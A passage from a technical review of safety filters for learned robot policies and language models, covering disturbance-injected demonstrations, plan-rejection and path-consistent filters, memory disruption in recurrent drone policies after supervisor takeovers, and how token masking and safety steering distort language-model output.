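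The filter had problems of its own. When it had to estimate the aircraft's position from camera images, it intervened too little and too late. With an estimator trained only on the demonstrations, the aircraft ran off the runway about as often as it did with no filter. On the real quadrotor, the filter used a model in which the machine tilts as soon as it receives a command. The real machine responded with a delay, which led to collisions in two of five flights on one obstacle course.

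### Putting recoveries into the demonstrations

Ciftci and colleagues propose changing the demonstrations so that the policy learns to recover. While the expert steers, a program adds a disturbance to each command, in the direction that brings the robot closest to danger. The recording keeps the expert's intended command as the correct action for that state. The program randomly varies the disturbance's maximum strength, so the recordings cover many degrees of danger.

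This resembles the random disturbances that Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues add to limit error growth, but the direction of the push matters. In a simulation of a wheeled robot driving between obstacles, three methods using random disturbances did not make the policy safer. Random pushes rarely bring the robot close to an obstacle, so the expert rarely has to demonstrate an escape.

Stronger disturbances made the policies safer but less efficient. In the runway task, raising the maximum disturbance from 0.1 to 0.5 reduced the share of runs that left the runway from 66% to 11%. The mean squared distance from the centre line, measured only in runs that stayed on the runway, rose from 9.5 to 14.1. Part of this rise may come from difficult runs that previously left the runway and so weren't counted. If the disturbance is too strong, even the expert can't recover, and the recording contains a crash.

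On the real quadrotor, the ordinary cloned policy collided in 11 of 20 flights over four obstacle courses. The policy trained with disturbances had no collisions in 20 flights, even without a filter, and two of the courses were new to it.

A filter may still take such a policy somewhere unfamiliar. Because the disturbances push the robot towards danger, the recordings cover the places where interventions begin. But the filter then steers the robot away from danger, possibly to a place that no recording covers. Ciftci and colleagues report that adding a filter to the new policy in the runway task reduced failures further without much loss of performance, which suggests that this wasn't a serious problem in that task.

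Cosner, Yue and Ames record demonstrations through a barrier filter that modifies the expert's commands. Ciftci and colleagues object that changing the commands can interfere with the task.

### Rejecting a plan and asking for another

A filter can also reject a whole plan and let the policy try again. *RAIL* (Jung, Anthony and colleagues, 2024) checks that each plan avoids collisions and that the robot can stop safely at the end of the part it will carry out. If a plan fails either check, the robot follows the last verified backup plan, which ends in a stop, while the policy proposes new plans.

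The experiments tested the filter on a point moving through two mazes and on a simulated arm that puts a can in a bin. Some of the maze demonstrations contained collisions, so the filter enforced a rule the policy hadn't learned. In the can task, all the demonstrations were safe. With the filter, every run that completed its task did so without breaking any safety rule.

| Task and policy | Success without the filter | Safe success without the filter | Safe success with the filter | Steps per run, without → with |
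|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium maze, diffusion policy | 100% | 15% | 97% | 278 → 310 |
| Large maze, diffusion policy | 100% | 15% | 95% | 470 → 532 |
| Can, diffusion policy | 78% | 58% | 68% | 723 → 1,385 |
| Can, ACT | 74% | 62% | 58% | 1,435 → 1,294 |

In the mazes, the filter prevented all collisions but reduced overall success by 3 to 5 percentage points. In the can task, overall success fell by 10 points for the diffusion policy and 16 for ACT. Safe success still rose by 10 points for the diffusion policy, but fell by 4 for ACT.

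The diffusion policy's runs in the can task took nearly twice as long with the filter. Jung and colleagues describe a run in which the policy repeatedly proposed unsafe plans until one passed. A diffusion policy's randomness probably helps here, because a new attempt from the same position can produce a different plan, while a policy that always produced the same plan could get stuck indefinitely.

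The filter also worked better when it approved shorter stretches of a plan. Across eight diffusion policies with different training settings, it raised safe success by an average of 9.25 points when the robot carried out eight steps per plan, and by 2.25 points when the robot carried out 16. For ACT, safe success rose by an average of 2 points with eight steps and fell by an average of 7.2 points with 16. Shorter stretches may help because a single unsafe step causes the filter to reject less of the plan, and because the policy replans sooner.

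In the large maze, the filter intervened much less often on a well-trained policy than on one from early in training, although training included no safety signal. Better imitation can therefore reduce interventions even if the demonstrators never worked with the filter.

### Correcting a plan while the policy generates it

*PC-Diffuser* (Ku and Lyu, 2026) applies path-consistent filtering to a diffusion planner for cars. The filter keeps the planned steering and changes only the speed. After each step in which the planner refines its plan, the filter corrects the current version and returns it to the planner, which can then adjust the rest of the plan to fit.

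They tested this on 68 simulated traffic scenes, which they chose because the original planner had crashed in them. Almost any change to the planner would therefore probably prevent some of the crashes.

| Method | Scenes with a collision |
|---|---|
| Original planner | 100% |
| Five other safety methods | 74–89% |
| Speed-only filter, applied once to the finished plan | 17% |
| Speed-only filter, applied at every refinement step | 10% |

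One of the five other methods was a barrier filter that looks ahead and can change the steering as well as the speed. With this filter, the car still collided in 79% of scenes and swerved into the oncoming lane in one. Most of the improvement therefore came while the correction was still outside the planner, and keeping to the planned path is a likely reason. The comparison does not isolate the effect of keeping to the path, because the filters also calculate their corrections differently.

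Applying the filter at every refinement step reduced collisions by a further 6.6 percentage points, and this benefit seems to have grown during a run. Sometimes no speed satisfied the filter's constraint, so the filter had to relax it. At the first simulated step, this happened 0.65 percentage points more often with the one-time correction than with repeated correction, and later in the runs the gap was about 2.5 points. Compounding would produce this pattern, although the difference is small. Repeated correction also took five times as long as the original planner, so it could produce only two plans a second.

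On a standard set of scenes, the overall driving score rose from 0.83 to 0.88, so the filter did not make ordinary driving worse. Ku and Lyu warn that an emergency stop, the usual fallback in path-consistent filters, can itself be dangerous in dense traffic. Even with their own filter, the car collided in about a tenth of the hardest scenes. They attribute this to the simulator, in which other cars sometimes close in from all sides.

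### Keeping the robot near its training data

A filter can be designed to avoid unfamiliar states. Castañeda, Nishimura and colleagues (2023), in *In-Distribution Barrier Functions*, train a neural network to serve as $h$. Its output is trained to be positive in states from safe demonstrations and negative in states that would follow from actions the demonstrators were unlikely to take. The filter then changes the policy's command only as much as should be needed to keep the robot in familiar states.

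The filter was tested in two simulations with only camera images as input. For a robot crossing a room with an obstacle, it cut the time spent in collision or outside the room from 46.7% to 0.3%. For a car in a corridor with four right-angle turns, it cut the time in contact with the walls from 81% to 1.6%. A simpler filter, which only blocked commands that the demonstrators were unlikely to give, reduced wall contact to 8.8% at its strictest setting. Its corrections in that test were 2.7 times as large in total, by a measure based on squared differences. The simpler filter judged each command separately, so it did not account for where a series of commands would lead.

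These results show that a filter can keep a robot close to its data, but not that this preserves the skill of a learned policy. The filtered policies were simple hand-written rules. The robot headed straight for its goal, and the car always drove straight ahead, so the filter had to steer it round every corner. Rules like these don't become less reliable in unfamiliar places. Castañeda and colleagues also state that their method gives no formal guarantee, because training enforces the conditions only at sampled points.

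Staying near the data also doesn't guarantee safety. The demonstrations avoided fixed walls and obstacles, so states near the data were safe. But if a person steps into the middle of a corridor, the position best covered by the demonstrations may become the most dangerous place for the delivery robot.

*TAIL-Safe* (Ahmed and Begum, 2026) describes a filter that steers a robot back to states from which its policy is likely to succeed. To find those states, Ahmed and Begum built a realistic simulator from photographs of the workspace and ran the policy in it about 500 times per task while moving objects and disturbing the robot. About 40% of the runs failed. They used the runs to train a neural network to predict the lowest score the robot would reach during the rest of the task. The score depends on whether the object is visible, recognisable and within a good grasp. If the predicted score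 for a proposed action is negative, the filter adjusts the action in small steps until the prediction is no longer negative.

On a real arm with disturbed objects and starting positions, the filter raised success from 25% to 100% in picking up a sweet and from 20% to 100% in placing it in a bowl. Ahmed and Begum report 50 runs per condition, but 25% of 50 is not a whole number, so either the percentage or the number of runs must be inexact. The filter intervened less than once per run on average, and recovery seems to have prevented further trouble. Interventions can therefore raise success if they lead the policy back to states it can handle.

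However, this filter protects the task, not people nearby. The results hold only for objects within 5 centimetres and 30 degrees of their usual position, beyond which the network's predictions become unreliable. The simulator could also be too optimistic, since it had predicted success for 8% of the real grasps that failed.

Ahmed and Begum also tested a learned barrier function that recognised unsafe states almost as well as their own network, but its corrections led back to safety in only 6.9% of cases. Its output hardly changed from one unsafe action to another, so it gave no indication of how to improve the action. They judged these recoveries with their own network, which may favour their method.

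### Safety training and add-on layers for vision-language-action models

Developers of vision-language-action models can also build the constraint into the model after it has learned from demonstrations. SafeVLA does this through reinforcement learning with limits on unsafe behaviour. AEGIS, the safety layer in *VLSA* (2025), instead adds explicit constraints while the robot runs, without further training. *VLSA* criticises SafeVLA's approach for treating safety as a soft objective, which leaves the robot's behaviour dependent on the model's uncertain outputs.

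*SafeDojo* (2026) argues that add-on safety layers make deployment safer but don't teach the model to avoid actions that will cause safety problems much later. SafeDojo therefore trains the model with a second network that predicts future video and the safety costs of each action.

*ShieldVLA* (2026) combines ideas from both approaches. A network estimates from camera images whether the robot can still stay safe. During training, the model pursues the task when the estimate indicates that the robot can stay safe, and otherwise learns to recover. Across five navigation and manipulation benchmarks, this reduced the total safety cost by an average of 57% and raised the success rate by 13 percentage points compared with SafeVLA. Learning to recover near unsafe states could also help after a filter intervenes, because the robot is often left close to the edge of the safe region.

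These figures compare two ways of training a model, so they don't show whether training works better than a layer such as AEGIS. The two approaches can also be combined. On the simulated drone, a penalty during training closed most of the gap between a policy with a filter added only at deployment and one trained through the filter. A vision-language-action model trained for safety might likewise need less correction from an added layer. Testing this would require running the same layer on a model before and after safety training and counting both interventions and completed tasks.

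## Experiments on handing control back to a policy with memory

Most robot policies in the experiments above choose each action from the latest images and joint positions, so an override can mislead them only by changing what they observe now. If a policy has a longer memory, what it stored during the override can mislead it too. Conrad and colleagues designed their drone experiments to separate the effect of that memory from the effect of the drone's new position, because comparing flights with and without an override mixes the two.

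### What the memory holds

A *recurrent* policy carries a list of numbers $h$ from step to step. At each step it combines the old list with the new observation $o_t$, and chooses its action from the result:

$$h_t = f(h_{t-1}, o_t), \qquad a_t = \pi(h_t).$$

Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst (2022), in *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments*, trained recurrent networks on simulated navigation tasks where they could calculate or closely approximate the correct probabilities of where the agent was. As training progressed, the networks' memory held more information about these probabilities when they mattered for the task, and less about irrelevant variables. The memory works as a running estimate of what the policy can't currently observe.

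The drone needed such an estimate because its destination was visible for half a second at a time and then hidden for four seconds, and it received noisy, delayed positions for at most the three nearest of ten other aircraft. A policy without memory never exceeded about 10% success with three aircraft around it, while the recurrent policy exceeded 75% at every traffic level up to ten. The drone flew at a constant 1.5 metres per second in a flat square 20 metres wide and controlled only its turning.

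### Matched flights

Conrad and colleagues flew each simulated trip twice with the same random seed, which fixed the start, the destination and the traffic. In the reference flight, the policy flew the whole way. In the other, a supervisor took over after 10 or 14 seconds and steered for one or two seconds. They ran 500 pairs per condition and left out pairs with a collision during the override or in the 1.5 seconds after it, since the supervisor might have caused those collisions.

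Their main measure is the *lost-success rate*, the share of pairs in which the reference flight succeeded and the interrupted flight failed.

| Supervisor | How it steered | Used in training | Lost successes, 1 s → 2 s override |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antagonistic | Away from the destination and towards the nearest aircraft, but avoiding an immediate collision | Yes | 25% → 30% |
| Hold-heading | Straight ahead, as after a lost radio link | No | 18–20% → 23% |
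| Handcrafted | By simple avoidance rules, from the policy's own observations | Yes | 18–20% → 23% |
| Max-separation | Away from the nearest aircraft, ignoring the destination | Yes | About 18% |
| Oracular | Towards the destination and around the traffic, using exact positions | Yes | Lowest at both durations |

The policy had trained with interruptions from the handcrafted supervisor, but never with the hold-heading supervisor. It lost about as many flights with the hold-heading supervisor as with the handcrafted one.

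The lost-success rate leaves out flights that an interruption saved. Suppose a policy succeeds on 80% of flights with or without an interruption, and the two outcomes in each pair are independent. Then 16% of pairs (0.8 × 0.2) would count as lost successes, and in another 16% only the interrupted flight would succeed. A rate of 15 to 20% is therefore weak evidence of harm. However, if the outcomes are independent and interruptions don't change the success rate, the lost-success rate can't exceed 25%, so the 30% for the antagonistic supervisor is hard to explain without real harm.

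Conrad and colleagues also compared one long interruption with several short ones. Four half-second interruptions gave a lost-success rate of about 30%, two one-second interruptions 37%, and a single two-second interruption 48%. (The conditions evidently differed from those in the table, where the rate for a two-second override was at most 30%.) Three one-second interruptions gave about 35%, less than the single two-second interruption, although the supervisor steered for three seconds in total. The length of the longest interruption seems to matter more than the total time.

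Three interruptions did no more harm than two, so there is no sign here that interruptions compounded. But these supervisors intervened on a schedule, so straying into traffic couldn't trigger further interventions.

### Reading the memory

Conrad and colleagues trained *linear probes* to find out what an interruption does to the memory. These are simple formulas that estimate a quantity, such as the drone's position, from the numbers in the memory. They fitted the probes on 250 reference flights and tested them on 250 others. A score of 1 means a perfect estimate, and 0 means the probe did no better than always guessing the average. The probes scored 0.80 to 0.86 on the drone's current position and 0.72 on its distance to the nearest aircraft. They could still estimate both quantities as they were three seconds earlier, with scores of 0.55 to 0.64.

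After an interruption, the probe scores mostly fell, with the largest drops for past quantities and the policy's next action. Scores for current quantities fell less, since the policy can partly rebuild these from new observations. Conrad and colleagues corrected for the possibility that the memory held the same information in a different form, but a linear probe can still miss information that the memory contains.

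Flights with larger drops also failed more often. The lost-success rate was 39% in the quarter of flights with the smallest drop and 54% in the quarter with the largest. This association remained after controlling for how far the drone was off its path, its heading error and its distance to the nearest aircraft at handback. It still doesn't establish that larger drops cause failures, because difficult traffic could both disturb the memory and cause the failure.

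### Transplanting the memory

The transplant experiment changes the memory and nothing else:

1. Conrad and colleagues flew the reference flight and the interrupted flight. The supervisor took over after 6 or 10 seconds and steered for two seconds.
2. At handback, they copied the policy's memory from the interrupted flight.
3. They replayed the reference flight up to the same moment, which put the drone and the traffic exactly where they had been without an interruption.
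4. They replaced the policy's memory with the copy and let it fly on.

Any difference from the reference flight must then come from the memory. The transplant raised the rate of later collisions by 4.6% (presumably percentage points). Memory alone can therefore cause collisions. Conrad and colleagues conclude that both the memory and the changed flight path contribute to the harm.

The experiment may not measure the memory's share accurately. In the interrupted flight, the memory recorded a detour that the drone had made, but after the transplant it records one that this drone never made, which adds a mismatch. If the figure follows the study's usual definition, it also counts collisions the transplant caused but not those it prevented. A useful control would be to transplant the memory of an uninterrupted flight that ended up equally far from the reference path.

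Zhang, Xiang and Chen (2026), in *Memory That Changes Action Is Not Memory That Guides It*, swapped the memories of robot-arm policies. In one task, the arm takes a block from a tray and must later return it to the same tray. By then the candidate trays are empty, so the policy can identify the right one only from memory. At a set point in the task, they replaced the policy's record of the past with one from a run that used a different tray, without changing the current input. Success fell to 0 of 48 runs for each of two policies, and in every run the arm went to the tray in the substituted record. When they put back each run's own record instead, the two policies succeeded in 48 and 47 of the 48 runs.

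No safety filter would create a false record this precise, so the result is an extreme case. In another task, Zhang, Xiang and Chen found that swapping memories changed the arm's commands in all 24 pairs they tested but never changed which tray it chose. A disturbed memory does little damage if the decision doesn't depend on it.

### Why the disturbance can last

Conrad and colleagues tested whether the effect of a two-second override on a policy's memory fades as new observations arrive. When they fed the same observations to the policy with its interrupted memory and with its reference memory, the difference between the two memories faded. It faded much less in actual flights, where each policy received observations from its own path. Their explanation is that the error compounds through a loop that includes the memory: the altered memory changes the commands, the commands change the path,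 and the new path supplies different observations, which alter the memory again.

Wang, He and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Memory in Model-Free RL with POPGym Arcade*, added noise to a single frame of recorded video games and found that this could change a recurrent policy's preferred action many steps later. Because they used recordings, they didn't test whether the policy would have recovered in play.

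Other recurrent policies do recover. In *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained policies to solve the same maze or game level repeatedly without clearing their memory between attempts. Once a policy had worked out the task, its memory went through the same cycle on every attempt. When they disturbed the memory or the agent's position, the policy briefly left the cycle and then returned to it. They attribute this partly to the repetition, because every attempt starts from the same place and supplies similar observations. A delivery robot on a fixed round might also benefit from repetition, but the drone flew each trip only once and had no familiar cycle to rejoin.

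### Resetting the memory

Conrad and colleagues found that clearing the policy's memory at handback caused more collisions, because it discards useful information along with anything misleading. A drone that has just lost its memory may have to fly for up to four seconds, or six metres, before its destination is visible again, and it can't slow down to wait. They also tried freezing or blanking the observations during the interruption, but neither reliably helped. The memory still changes in both cases, because it keeps updating from the frozen or blank input.

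A policy whose memory is reset can do worse than one that never had a memory. Zhao, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *DRAM*, added a memory to a robot-arm policy and tested it on ten long tasks, with 300 runs per setting. The policy with memory succeeded in 99.0% of runs, compared with 96.0% for the original. When they cleared the memory every 8, 32 or 128 camera frames, success fell to between 73% and 76%. Lost information alone doesn't explain a fall below the original policy's success rate. The new policy had probably come to rely on its memory, which during training was empty only at the start of a task.

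This fits the *unexplored states hypothesis* from *Understanding and Improving Length Generalization in Recurrent Models* (2025), which is that a recurrent model can fail when its memory is in a state that training never produced. The memory can therefore be out of distribution even when the vehicle is somewhere familiar. One of the most effective remedies in the paper was to start some training sequences with the memory left over from a different sequence.

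Resetting a policy's memory matters less when the policy can quickly recover the lost information. *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019) describes a simulated hand that flipped a cube 50 times in a row. The policy's memory held information such as the cube's size, which it could infer within about five seconds of handling the cube. Clearing the memory partway through slowed the next flip, but the chance of failure stayed close to zero, partly because the cube was already well positioned in the hand.

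Another option is to restore the important part of the memory instead of clearing all of it. Zhang, Xiang and Chen tested a policy on a task in which an arm exchanges two blocks. The policy completed 26 of 36 runs when they left its memory alone, but only 6 when they wiped the memory and let it continue. Restoring a single protected item of 4,096 bytes, saved before the fault, raised the number of completed runs to 20, the same as rebuilding the whole memory. This works only if developers know which part of the memory to protect.

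### Telling the policy about the interruption

Conrad and colleagues' own remedy is to tell the policy when somebody else is steering. The standard policy observes which turns the drone made, but not who chose them. The new policies receive two more inputs: the turn that the policy itself last proposed, and a flag that is 1 if a supervisor replaced it. The flag resembles the error message that a language-model agent can receive when a guardrail rejects a tool call. Conrad and colleagues tried three ways of using these inputs:

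- The *dual-feature* design processes the flight observations and the interruption inputs separately, then feeds both into one memory.
- The *dual-memory* design keeps a separate memory for each and combines them only when it chooses an action.
- The *gated* design uses the interruption inputs to strengthen, weaken or shift each flight observation before it enters the memory.

| Type of interruption | Measure | Standard policy | New designs |
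|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduled | Collisions after handback | 15% | 4–6% |
| Scheduled | Lost successes | 23% | 7–14% |
| Triggered by nearby aircraft, with some randomness | Lost successes | 47% | 24–38% |
| Human operator | Lost successes | 65% | 21–25% |

In the scheduled tests, the best results were 74% fewer collisions after handback and 69% fewer lost successes. Without interruptions, the new policies did about as well as the standard one or better. Where their uninterrupted success rate was higher, reshuffling alone would produce fewer lost successes, which may explain part of the gain.

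The standard policy had trained with the same interruptions, so exposure to them was not enough by itself. This fits the theorem of Oh and colleagues, which covers takeovers at random times only if the policy can observe them. The share of training flights with an interruption rose to half, and each interruption lasted between half a second and two seconds. In every version, the training program didn't credit the policy's proposals with what happened while the supervisor was in control, which avoids the confusion between proposed and executed actions described earlier.

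The extra information probably accounts for much of the gain, because the dual-feature design is close to a standard policy with two more inputs. But how the policy uses the information also matters. The supervisor whose interruptions were most like a safety filter's always took over when another aircraft was within two metres, and handed back control once all were more than three metres away or after six seconds. With this supervisor, the lost-success rate was about 24% for the dual-feature design, 29% for the gated design and 47% for dual memory, which did little better than the standard policy. Conrad and colleagues suggest that dual memory does worse because the interruption inputs can't affect how it stores the flight observations.

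Every policy in these tests had encountered interruptions in training, so the tests don't measure the full performance loss from a filter added only at deployment, which could well be larger. The human results come from one operator and 40 interrupted flights per design. Conrad and colleagues call for more training seeds and tests with three-dimensional flight and realistic communication delays. A drone that can hover might lose fewer flights, since it could wait after handback until its destination came back into view.

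## Language models: filtering text as it is generated

A language model chooses each token based on all the text before it, so that text corresponds to the robot's position in earlier sections. If a filter changes a reply halfway through, the model has to continue text it would rarely have written itself, and each token it adds becomes input for the next. Errors can't compound if a classifier stops the reply instead, because the model has nothing to continue.

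### How masking changes what a model writes

Suppose a user asks for something harmful, and the model can open its reply with A, an agreement, or B, a polite refusal. It opens with A 90% of the time and B 10% of the time. It then continues safely 1% of the time after A and 90% of the time after B. A token mask removes the unsafe continuations but allows both openings, because a safe reply can follow either one. The masked model therefore still opens with A 90% of the time, and must then continue safely, which the unmasked model would do only 1% of the time after A.

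Now suppose the developers let the model write whole replies without a mask and discard the unsafe ones. Safe replies that open with A have probability 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009, and those that open with B have probability 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. Only about 9% of the remaining replies open with A.

| Reply | No filter | Token mask | Whole replies, unsafe ones discarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opens with A, safe | 0.9% | 90% | 9% |
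| Opens with B, safe | 9% | 10% | 91% |
| Unsafe | 90.1% | 0% | 0% |

This distortion would occur even if the model's probabilities were perfectly accurate, because the mask checks whether a safe ending is still possible but not how likely the model is to write one. Generating whole replies and discarding the unsafe ones avoids the distortion, but it takes about ten attempts per safe reply here, and far more if safe replies are rarer.

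Park, Wang and colleagues described this problem in *Grammar-Aligned Decoding* (2024) for masks that enforce a grammar, meaning a set of formal rules such as those of a programming language. The ideal correction multiplies the probability of each token by the chance that the model, writing freely from there, would end up with a valid text:

$$p^*(x_i \mid x_{<i}) \;\propto\; p(x_i \mid x_{<i})\; P(\text{valid} \mid x_{\le i}).$$

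In the example, the weights become 0.9 × 0.01 for A and 0.1 × 0.9 for B, which gives the 9% and 91% in the last column. *AdapTrack* (2025) states the same goal in terms of ratios. If the unfiltered model gives one valid text twice the probability of another, the filtered model should too.

Nobody can calculate the second factor exactly for a long text, because that requires summing over every possible continuation. Park and colleagues' algorithm, ASAp, starts with an estimate that is too high and lowers it whenever a sample reaches a dead end. According to *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025), it can need thousands of samples before it begins to converge.

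In *The Parser Already Knows*, Özgü, Wu and colleagues (2026) estimated the factor in advance. For each grammar, they collected 1,000 texts that the model wrote without a mask and checked which were valid. They then trained a small network to predict validity from the current position in the grammar and the next token. On average, the corrected output was four to five times closer to the ideal distribution than masked output, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, and took at most 1.25 times as long to generate. ASAp was up to 20 times slower than plain masking, and its output was further from the ideal.

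A safety filter would need a similar estimate of whether a half-written reply will end up harmless, which is harder to obtain because no parser can track how close a text is to being harmful. Even the ideal correction only preserves the relative probabilities the model assigns to the texts that the filter permits. If those probabilities are all low, the output will still be text that the model was unlikely to write without the filter.

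### When masks lower the quality of the output

Code gives the clearest measurements because researchers can run tests on it. *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation* (Biagiola, Cesario and colleagues, 2026) studies a filter that blocks type errors in TypeScript, such as passing a word to a function that expects a number. The filter also rejects some valid code, including any call to a function defined later in the program. A small model working without the filter wrote 4,231 programs that compiled, and the filter would have rejected 982 of them.

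In one task, the model had to count palindromes. Without the filter, it called a function named "isPalindrome" and defined it later. The filter let the model write "is" but blocked the rest of the name. The model instead completed it as "isNaN", an existing function that checks something else, and later wrote a helper function that the program never used. The program compiled but was wrong. In other cases, the model repeated the same tokens until it ran out of time.

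On a standard set of 159 problems, the filter lowered the share of correct programs from 82.3% to 72.3% for Qwen2.5-32B, the strongest of six models, and from 35.7% to 32.0% for the weakest. Unfamiliar text probably doesn't explain the whole drop. For Qwen2.5-32B, runs that hit a time or length limit account for up to 3.5 of the 10 percentage points, and crashes of the filter software account for roughly three more.

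Biagiola and colleagues also measured the probability the model assigned to each program. At the lowest temperature, which makes the model's choices least random, filtered programs were significantly less likely than unfiltered ones on about 22% of tasks. For the small model they examined in detail, the runs that hit a limit were the least likely of all. When that model solved a problem both with and without the filter, the two sets of programs were about equally likely. This pattern is consistent with a filter that does harm only when it forces the model away from what it would usually generate.

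A second experiment kept the task fixed and varied the filter. The models wrote configuration files in a simple format called TOML, and the table shows how many of their files matched the reference exactly.

| Filter | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-Coder-Next-80B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.3% | 40.3% | 62.5% |
| Full TOML grammar | 48.1% | 41.3% | 62.5% |
| Same, but no comments | 48.1% | 41.3% | 62.5% |
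| Same, but no optional spaces | 33.9% | 29.2% | 15.7% |
| Same, but no space before "=" | 28.6% | 39.7% | 1.9% |

With the full grammar, the filter helped the weakest model a lot and didn't harm the others. Forbidding a single optional space, which carries no meaning, made the newest and largest model run out of time or tokens in 97% of runs. The stricter rule against all optional spaces did less damage to two of the three models, perhaps because "foo=1" is a more common way to write such a line than "foo= 1". The harm therefore depends more on whether a filter forbids what the model habitually writes than on how much it forbids.

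*The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (2026) makes a similar point by measuring distortion from the share of probability the mask leaves available at each step. If that share is $Z$, the divergence between the masked and original distributions is $-\ln Z$. In the earlier example, the divergence is 4.6 after opening A and 0.1 after opening B. These amounts add up over a text. The paper proposes letting the model write a free draft first and then produce the constrained version with the draft in view, so that the permitted tokens are already likely. On school mathematics problems with answers in JSON, a strict data format, this raised a one-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 15.2% to 39.0% and a slightly larger model's from 49.4% to 73.9%.

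*The Constraint Tax* (2026) attributes such losses in small models partly to a lack of room to reason, because a rigid format forces intermediate steps into fields designed for other software. The model can then produce a valid file that contains a wrong answer.

Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026) dispute that masking itself is to blame in *Constrained Decoding*. They prove that masking cannot lower the probability of the correct answer if that answer satisfies the constraint and the prompt and preceding reasoning stay the same. Masking divides the answer's original probability by the product of the shares $Z$ at each step, and none of these shares exceeds 1.

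The theorem is consistent with the earlier example. Masking raised the probability of the safe reply that opens with B from 9% to 10%, so it did no harm by the theorem's standard, but discarding unsafe replies would have raised that probability to 91%. The theorem compares masking with no filter, and an answer in the wrong format counts as a failure. It doesn't apply to the TypeScript filter, which excluded many correct programs.

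Nguyen and colleagues had one model reason freely and a second extract the answer, with or without a mask. On a task of joining the last letters of several names, the mask raised accuracy by 2.8 to 5.8 percentage points for each of six models. They conclude that many of the losses in earlier studies came from comparing different prompts and output formats. A mask that acts only on a short final answer also leaves little text in which an error could spread.

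### Guiding the model instead of blocking words

Some filters make safer text more likely without forbidding any text. In *reward-guided decoding*, a second model scores possible continuations, and the program raises the probability of those with high scores. *Activation steering* adds a fixed vector, such as one associated with refusing, to the model's internal values while it runs. Both methods usually act on every token, even in harmless replies, so they can shift the whole text slightly rather than disrupting it at one point.

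Reward-guided decoding can introduce a distribution shift in the filter itself when a reward model trained on complete texts has to score partial ones. Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2024) showed in *A Critical Look at Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* that such models are unsuited to this task, so they trained theirs on partial texts. O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024) found in *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* that using activation steering to strengthen a refusal feature made a model safer but lowered its scores on general benchmarks, even for harmless questions.

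One way to limit this drawback is to switch the guidance on only when it is needed. Krishna, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangled Safety Adapters Enable Efficient Guardrails and Flexible Inference-Time Alignment*, add a small network that takes the main model's internal activations as input and produces its own scores for the next token. The system mixes these with the main model's scores, and in the targeted version it does so only if a classifier flags the user's request as unsafe. The targeted version raised safety on a benchmark of harmful requests by 93% and kept 98% of the original model's performance in ordinary conversation. The loss in conversation was 8 percentage points smaller than with ordinary safety fine-tuning.

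Saglam and Kalogerias (2026), in *Test-Time Safety Alignment*, change the model's input instead. A model converts each word of the prompt into a list of numbers, called an embedding. Their method generates a reply, has a moderation service score it for harm, and adjusts the embeddings slightly until the score falls. It keeps the reply generated from the adjusted embeddings, so the model never has to continue text that was altered partway through. The adjusted input could still be unfamiliar to the model, so Saglam and Kalogerias limit how far the embeddings can move. On five models, the method removed nearly all replies that the service flagged, usually within two adjustments. They report that harm scores did not rise for harmless prompts, but these scores don't measure whether replies became less accurate or useful.

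### Whether errors in the text lead to more errors

Like the learner in Kääriäinen's example, a language model learns from existing text but in use reads its own output, including its mistakes. Researchers call this mismatch *exposure bias*. *Do SpeechLMs Hear Their Own Opinions?* (2026) traces how later work treated it as the compounding error of imitation learning, while other work questioned how large it is in open-ended writing.

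A common way to measure exposure bias compares a model with a better one that it learned to imitate. *DistillLens* (2026) uses a version in which $R(l)$ is the model's total error over $l$ tokens when it reads its own text, and $\epsilon(l)$ is its average error per token without exposure bias. The excess error, as a percentage, is

$$\frac{R(l)-l\,\epsilon(l)}{l\,\epsilon(l)}\times 100.$$

Suppose a model would have an error of 0.02 per token without exposure bias, or 2 over 100 tokens. If it accumulates an error of 3 instead, the excess is 50%.

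*Beyond Next-Token Alignment* (2026) reports that, for a model that handles images and text, the gap between the two totals widened as replies got longer. This confirms that the model did worse on its own text, but it is not enough to show compounding, because the gap between running totals also widens when the extra error per token stays constant.

According to a well-known argument, long outputs are bound to fail even if errors don't compound. If each token is wrong with probability $e$, a text of $n$ tokens has no errors with probability $(1-e)^n$, which is 37% for 1,000 tokens at an error rate of one in a thousand. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) objects that this calculation treats errors as independent and all tokens as equally important, whereas a model can look back over its text and recover from small errors.

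Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, tested for compounding directly. They gave models a list of words with a number for each, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. To separate the effect of earlier mistakes from that of a long conversation, they edited the model's earlier answers so that a chosen share were wrong. The more of these answers were wrong, the less accurate the model was at turn 100. Larger models still showed the effect, but models that reason before they answer did not. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) cites this finding.

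Compounding therefore occurs in models that answer immediately, but it seems much weaker in models that can check their work before answering. The task may favour reasoning, however, because a model that detects a wrong total can recalculate it from the words in the conversation.

von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, come closer to what a filter does when it edits text. They took correct reasoning by nine open models, changed it at one of five points and let the same model continue. Some changes replaced a step with an unrelated paragraph from Wikipedia or added a false statement. The models nearly always still reached the right answer, although the smallest was clearly less reliable. The strongest stayed above 99% accuracy even after five wrong steps in one piece of reasoning. All the problems were ones that every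 model could solve when left alone, so recovery may be less reliable on harder ones.

Which model had written the earlier text made little difference. The strongest model usually succeeded on 97.1% of the problems when it continued the weakest model's altered reasoning, and on 99.3% when it continued its own. For the weakest model, the figures were 67.1% after the strongest model's reasoning and 65.3% after its own. A capable model therefore has little trouble continuing text it did not write.

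Recovering from the Wikipedia paragraphs more than tripled the length of the models' reasoning on average, but two models account for much of the increase. For the other seven, the increase was between 53% and 167%.

Accuracy fell most consistently after the edit that looked least harmful, in which another model reworded the reasoning so far without changing its meaning. This removed expressions of doubt such as "wait, let me check", and the models continued in the same confident tone. The share of sentences expressing doubt fell from about 15% to 8%, and seven of the nine models wrote shorter reasoning. A filter that tidies up a model's wording could have the same effect without removing any facts.

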